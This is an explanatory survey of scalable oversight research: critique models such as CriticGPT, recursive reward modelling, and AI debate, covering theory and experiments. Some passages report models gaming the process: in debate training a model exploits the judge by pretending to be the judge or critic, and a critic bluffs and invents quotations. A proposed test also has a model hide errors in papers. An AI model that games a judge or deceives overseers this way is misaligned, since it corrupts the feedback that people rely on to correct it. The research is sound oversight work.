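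Experiments can test whether people can confirm a flaw that someone else points out. Christiano asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that one could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. He had looked at entries from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. He also suggested using fields where the truth comes out in the end. For example, if Alice says that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still show that the hole exists by breaking into the program.

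In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw. The flaw was hard to notice but easy to confirm once Heawood had described it. To test systematically how easy flaws are to confirm, researchers could plant them in code, give judges a mixture of true and false claims about them, and measure how the judges' time and errors grow with the size of the program. The false claims are needed because a judge who accepted every claim would otherwise get a perfect score.

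In alignment research, whether checking is easier than producing probably depends on the kind of research. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), separates work that people can measure with a number, work they can test with experiments, and work they can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. He is fairly optimistic about the first two and worried about the last, where people have a poor record of settling disagreements. The best recent results are in the first kind. The AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) beat experienced researchers at reducing ten alignment failures, but the paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

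Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that checking each paper separately may not be enough. Suppose ten papers all provide evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If the odds that it is start out even and each paper independently halves them, they fall to about one in 1,000. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, the probability is still about 10%. Every paper could pass a careful review and the overall estimate could still be too low by a factor of 100.

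Bowkis and colleagues propose testing judges on research where the right answer is already known. Non-experts could judge questions that experts can settle, or a model could work on problems that researchers solved after its training data ended. In another proposed test, one team has a model hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help. If the second team found nearly all of them, that would support Christiano's view, at least for errors of that kind. Errors that arise from ordinary training could still be harder to find than those a model hides on request.

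## Critiques and debate

Suppose a user asks for a program that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". The model writes code that opens any file whose path starts with "/safedir". But "/safedir-private/passwords" also starts with "/safedir", so the code would open that file too. Many reviewers would miss this flaw, though almost any programmer could confirm it within seconds once someone pointed it out. A critic model searches for flaws like this, so the judge only has to confirm them.

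### Critiques that help people find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques by imitating those of human labellers. The labellers read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and wrote down what was wrong with the summary. In one example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

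Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries of longer passages, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% alone, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Extra criticisms are useful only if they are correct. In a stricter test, some writers produced summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice, and recorded what it was. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help did not noticeably lead labellers to accept bad criticisms.

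### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A critic can help only if it can put a flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities, measuring each by the quality of the answers it leads to:

- *Producing*: the average quality of one answer from the model.
- *Recognising*: the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own estimate of whether each contains a flaw.
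- *Explaining*: the quality of the better of two answers when the model criticises both and a person, or a program that knows the truth, prefers the one with the less serious valid criticism.

If a model gets better results by recognising flaws than by explaining them, it can detect flaws that it doesn't explain to people. Recognising and explaining flaws both gave better results than producing answers, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. Recognising did better than explaining on summaries and on satisfiability problems, where a critique only has to name one part of a formula that the proposed answer makes false. Explaining did better on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap between recognising and explaining was about the same for small and large models, so there was no sign that it would disappear as models grew.

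This difference need not come entirely from hidden knowledge about the answer. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary has a flaw without knowing what the flaw is. Explaining also has an advantage over recognising, because the person who checks the critiques can discard wrong guesses.

### A critic for code

OpenAI later trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF instead of imitation. It caught the "/safedir" mistake in an answer from ChatGPT. To produce the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, explained each one as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the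 comparisons to train a reward model for critiques. Because the contractors already knew about one real bug, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who reviewed code with help from CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, outperformed those without it 60% of the time. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT invented more problems than they did, however. A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also raises more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited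 CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough reviews than contractors alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged, but they still suggest that a critic can direct people's attention to answers that need rechecking. Nobody trained a new model on the improved judgements, so the experiment doesn't show whether critiques lead to better code.

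If a critique is too hard to judge, another model can criticise the critique. This is an example of *recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided, such as finding errors in short programs. They then use it to help them judge a harder task, train a second assistant on those judgements, and so on. Wu and colleagues used a variant to summarise books. Recursive reward modelling depends on each assistant's task being easier to judge than the task it helps with, and Saunders and colleagues give an example where this may fail. Judging a plan for climate change may require answers to economic questions, which may require predictions about the climate.

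### The rules of debate

In debate, the critic is an opponent who gains when the first model loses. Irving and colleagues define the game as follows:

1. Two models, Alice and Bob, receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the debate and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and both models train by playing against each other.

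Suppose Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears nothing about Alaska's summers or Hawaii's beaches, because each side picks the argument it considers decisive. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was still a good enough reply to her original answer, Alaska.

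The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a model trained to win should learn to be honest, because its opponent would expose a lie. Neither model has to argue for something false, and both may give the same answer. After training, users need only the answer. Whether the claim holds depends on the subject and the judge, so only experiments can settle it.

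A reward model trained on people's verdicts in some debates can score the rest, so people don't have to judge every debate. Irving and colleagues expect this model to need less data than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

### From P to PSPACE

Debate extends the comparison with complexity theory in which imitation corresponds to P and judged success to NP. Let H again be a judge that runs in polynomial time. If Alice gives an answer x and Bob gives an objection y, Alice can win exactly when there is an x for which H(q, x, y) is true for every y. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every":

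| Moves before the verdict | Alice can win if | Complexity class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Imitation |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reward from a judge |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | An answer and an objection |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | Debate with n moves |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Debate of polynomial length |

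Ordinary training with a reward model is the one-move case, in which Alice answers and nobody replies.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A debate can settle such problems by narrowing a dispute about the whole run of the algorithm to a single step. Suppose the algorithm uses m bits of memory. These can hold at most 2^m patterns, so the algorithm either finishes within 2^m steps or loops forever. One debater, Alice, claims that it ends with "yes" and states what the memory contains at the halfway point. If she is lying, her account of at least one half of the run must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which half. Alice then states what the memory contains halfway through that half. After m rounds they disagree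 about only one step, which the judge can check.

### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round she has to give counts for the two halves of the disputed range, and the judge checks that they add up to her previous claim.

| Round | Alice's claim for the first half | Alice's claim for the second half | Half that Bob disputes |
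|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8: four primes | 9 to 16: three primes | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 9 to 12: one prime | 13 to 16: two primes | 13 to 16 |
| 3 | 13 to 14: one prime | 15 to 16: one prime | 15 to 16 |
| 4 | 15: prime | 16: not prime | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but because her total is wrong, her count for at least one half would still be wrong in every round. If she had truthfully said six, she could have given true counts whichever half Bob disputed, and the judge's test of the last number would have proved her right. Counting the primes up to about a trillion would take 40 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

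Bob can win only if he knows which half is wrong, so he needs to know the true counts. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. With n = 200, that is about 10³⁰ steps, far more than any computer could do. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

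Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this objection in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*. It covers tasks that can be done in a polynomial number of steps, some of which may be questions to a person. In a simple version, Alice writes out every step, and Bob repeats the work and points out any wrong step. The judge checks only that step. An honest debater only has to do the task once, and a dishonest one gains nothing from enormous computing power, because a wrong result requires a wrong step. But a model that reaches the right answer without explicit reasoning may have no steps to write down.

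A second objection is that a liar can hide an error in a long argument that neither side fully understands. Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake, because each step looks about 99% likely to be right. If he has to point to one step, he will probably choose a sound one and lose. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It is a serious objection because Alice may not know where the mistake is either, so she can use this strategy without being any cleverer than Bob.

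In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* to reduce this risk. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each part a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice can challenge a probability she thinks is wrong. In the example, Bob gives every step 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has good reason not to accept the conclusion. Alice can't win by challenging a single step, because Bob's estimate for it is nearly right.

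The same arithmetic would count against a true conclusion if it rested on 100 steps that Bob could only call 99% likely each. The guarantee therefore needs a stability condition, which roughly requires Alice to have an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. It is unclear how often true claims in real research have arguments like that.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that the debaters' objective also matters. The paper proves that minimising worst-case losses isn't enough. For the debater who responds, the worst case is that every answer it disputes is right and nothing it says can change the verdict, so it loses all T rounds whatever its strategy. Even a useless responder therefore counts as optimal. The debaters can instead minimise *regret*, which is how much more they lose than they would have with the best available strategy. In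 the paper's example, the debate makes few mistakes when the debaters minimise regret, but many when they minimise worst-case losses.

### How much the judge has to read

Alice's written steps could fill a library, but the judge needs to read very little of them. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output of that gate and its two inputs, which takes

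log₂ s + 3 bits.

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits. The judge can't read many fewer if the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, could end up reading any of at most 2^k different bits, so a question with a million relevant bits requires reading about 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to every problem that an efficient debate can decide. The number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In the proof, Alice also writes out the judge's reasoning, and Bob points to an error in it. This works when the judge is a computer program, but nobody can write out a person's reasoning gate by gate. The result also limits only how much the judge reads, not how long judging takes, and a single hard question can take a person all day. Because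 the judge makes so few checks, the verdict depends heavily on each one being right.

### A judge that sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about a pixel's value. Each debater chose its pixels using a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before every move.

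The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the dishonest one chose half of them. With four pixels, the judge identified 48.2% of the digits from random pixels, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the debates.

Much of this gain came from requiring the liar to name a digit at the start. Without that requirement, the liar could win with any wrong digit, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s. The debaters couldn't reveal black background pixels, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge that part of an 8 was missing.

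### Judges who have not read the story

Later experiments used text but still gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories of about 6,000 tokens. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the story and could show the judge short quotations. The judge hadn't read it and had to choose between two answers.

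Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or quotation. In 52% of their mistakes after consultancies, the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled experts should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

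Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from model debaters on the same kind of story. Each debater wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and a model without access to the story chose the most persuasive. These are the shares of questions that judges answered correctly:

| Help for the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
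|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One expert, right half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, because it helped the side with the correct answer more, but making a lone expert more persuasive lowered it. Wen and colleagues had found that training a model to win people's approval misled them, and having an opponent seems to prevent some of that. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also reports that judges became more accurate as debaters evolved better strategies for winning, though it calls this fairly weak evidence about perfect play.

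### When the judge can see everything

A judge who hasn't read the story can benefit from debate simply because the debaters supply quotations. Debate would be more useful if it also helped a judge who has all the information but understands it less well than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. On tasks where the judge had all the information, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

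The researchers also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and right ones slightly more often. This could matter more for training than average accuracy, since a judge that accepts a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

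In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models on programming problems and visual puzzles with hidden rules. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a second copy, the critic, argued for or against it, and a weaker model judged the solution. The table shows the gain in the judge's score from adding the critic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions.

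| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two results are not. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

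Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which the two-move game already includes. Either longer debates add little on tasks like these, or the models don't yet use the extra moves well.

### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge who starts with a false belief may dismiss the evidence against it, a concern Irving and colleagues raised in 2018. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and let them discuss these with the model. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Neither study included rebuttals,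 so both tested only the simplest form of debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a more optimistic finding about people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants about little-known science and technology, such as whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. After the participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single expert arguing for one side brought no improvement.

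The rise is statistically significant, but the final figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. Some of the gain could therefore have come from people losing confidence in a false belief without learning the truth. The single-expert group also started higher, at about 51%, so it had less false belief to correct.

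Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges to reduce bias. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, weighted votes by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. None of the ways of combining judges significantly helped the AI models. When AI models judged alone, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

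### Training with debate

Most of these experiments did not train the debaters, although the method is meant for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no answer key and did not change during training. In the ordinary version, Alice writes a solution and her reward is the share of the judge's eight verdicts that accept it. In the debate version, Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides, and he receives the remaining share. If six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. A single model learned both roles.

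Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She pretended to be the judge or Bob in her solutions, and was doing so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
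| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge and the answer key. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so avoiding the later collapse may be more useful than the extra two points. But some of the delay before any collapse may be due to slower learning, because the debate version made smaller updates to the model and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions.

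The researchers had to limit Bob to 150 words because the judge favoured length. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers think the players will exploit the judge unless something restrains them, but the limit may keep Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms.

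When the judge was weakened by cutting off its reasoning, Bob began to bluff and invented quotations from Alice's solution. Alice's replies were full of capital letters and accusations, but letting her reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Rebuttals can therefore help in training, at least when the judge is very weak.

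Bob seems to have known more than he could convey. In a separate test with an answer key, he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between recognising flaws in summaries and explaining them. Here the judge may be part of the problem, because a correct explanation earns no reward if the judge doesn't accept it.
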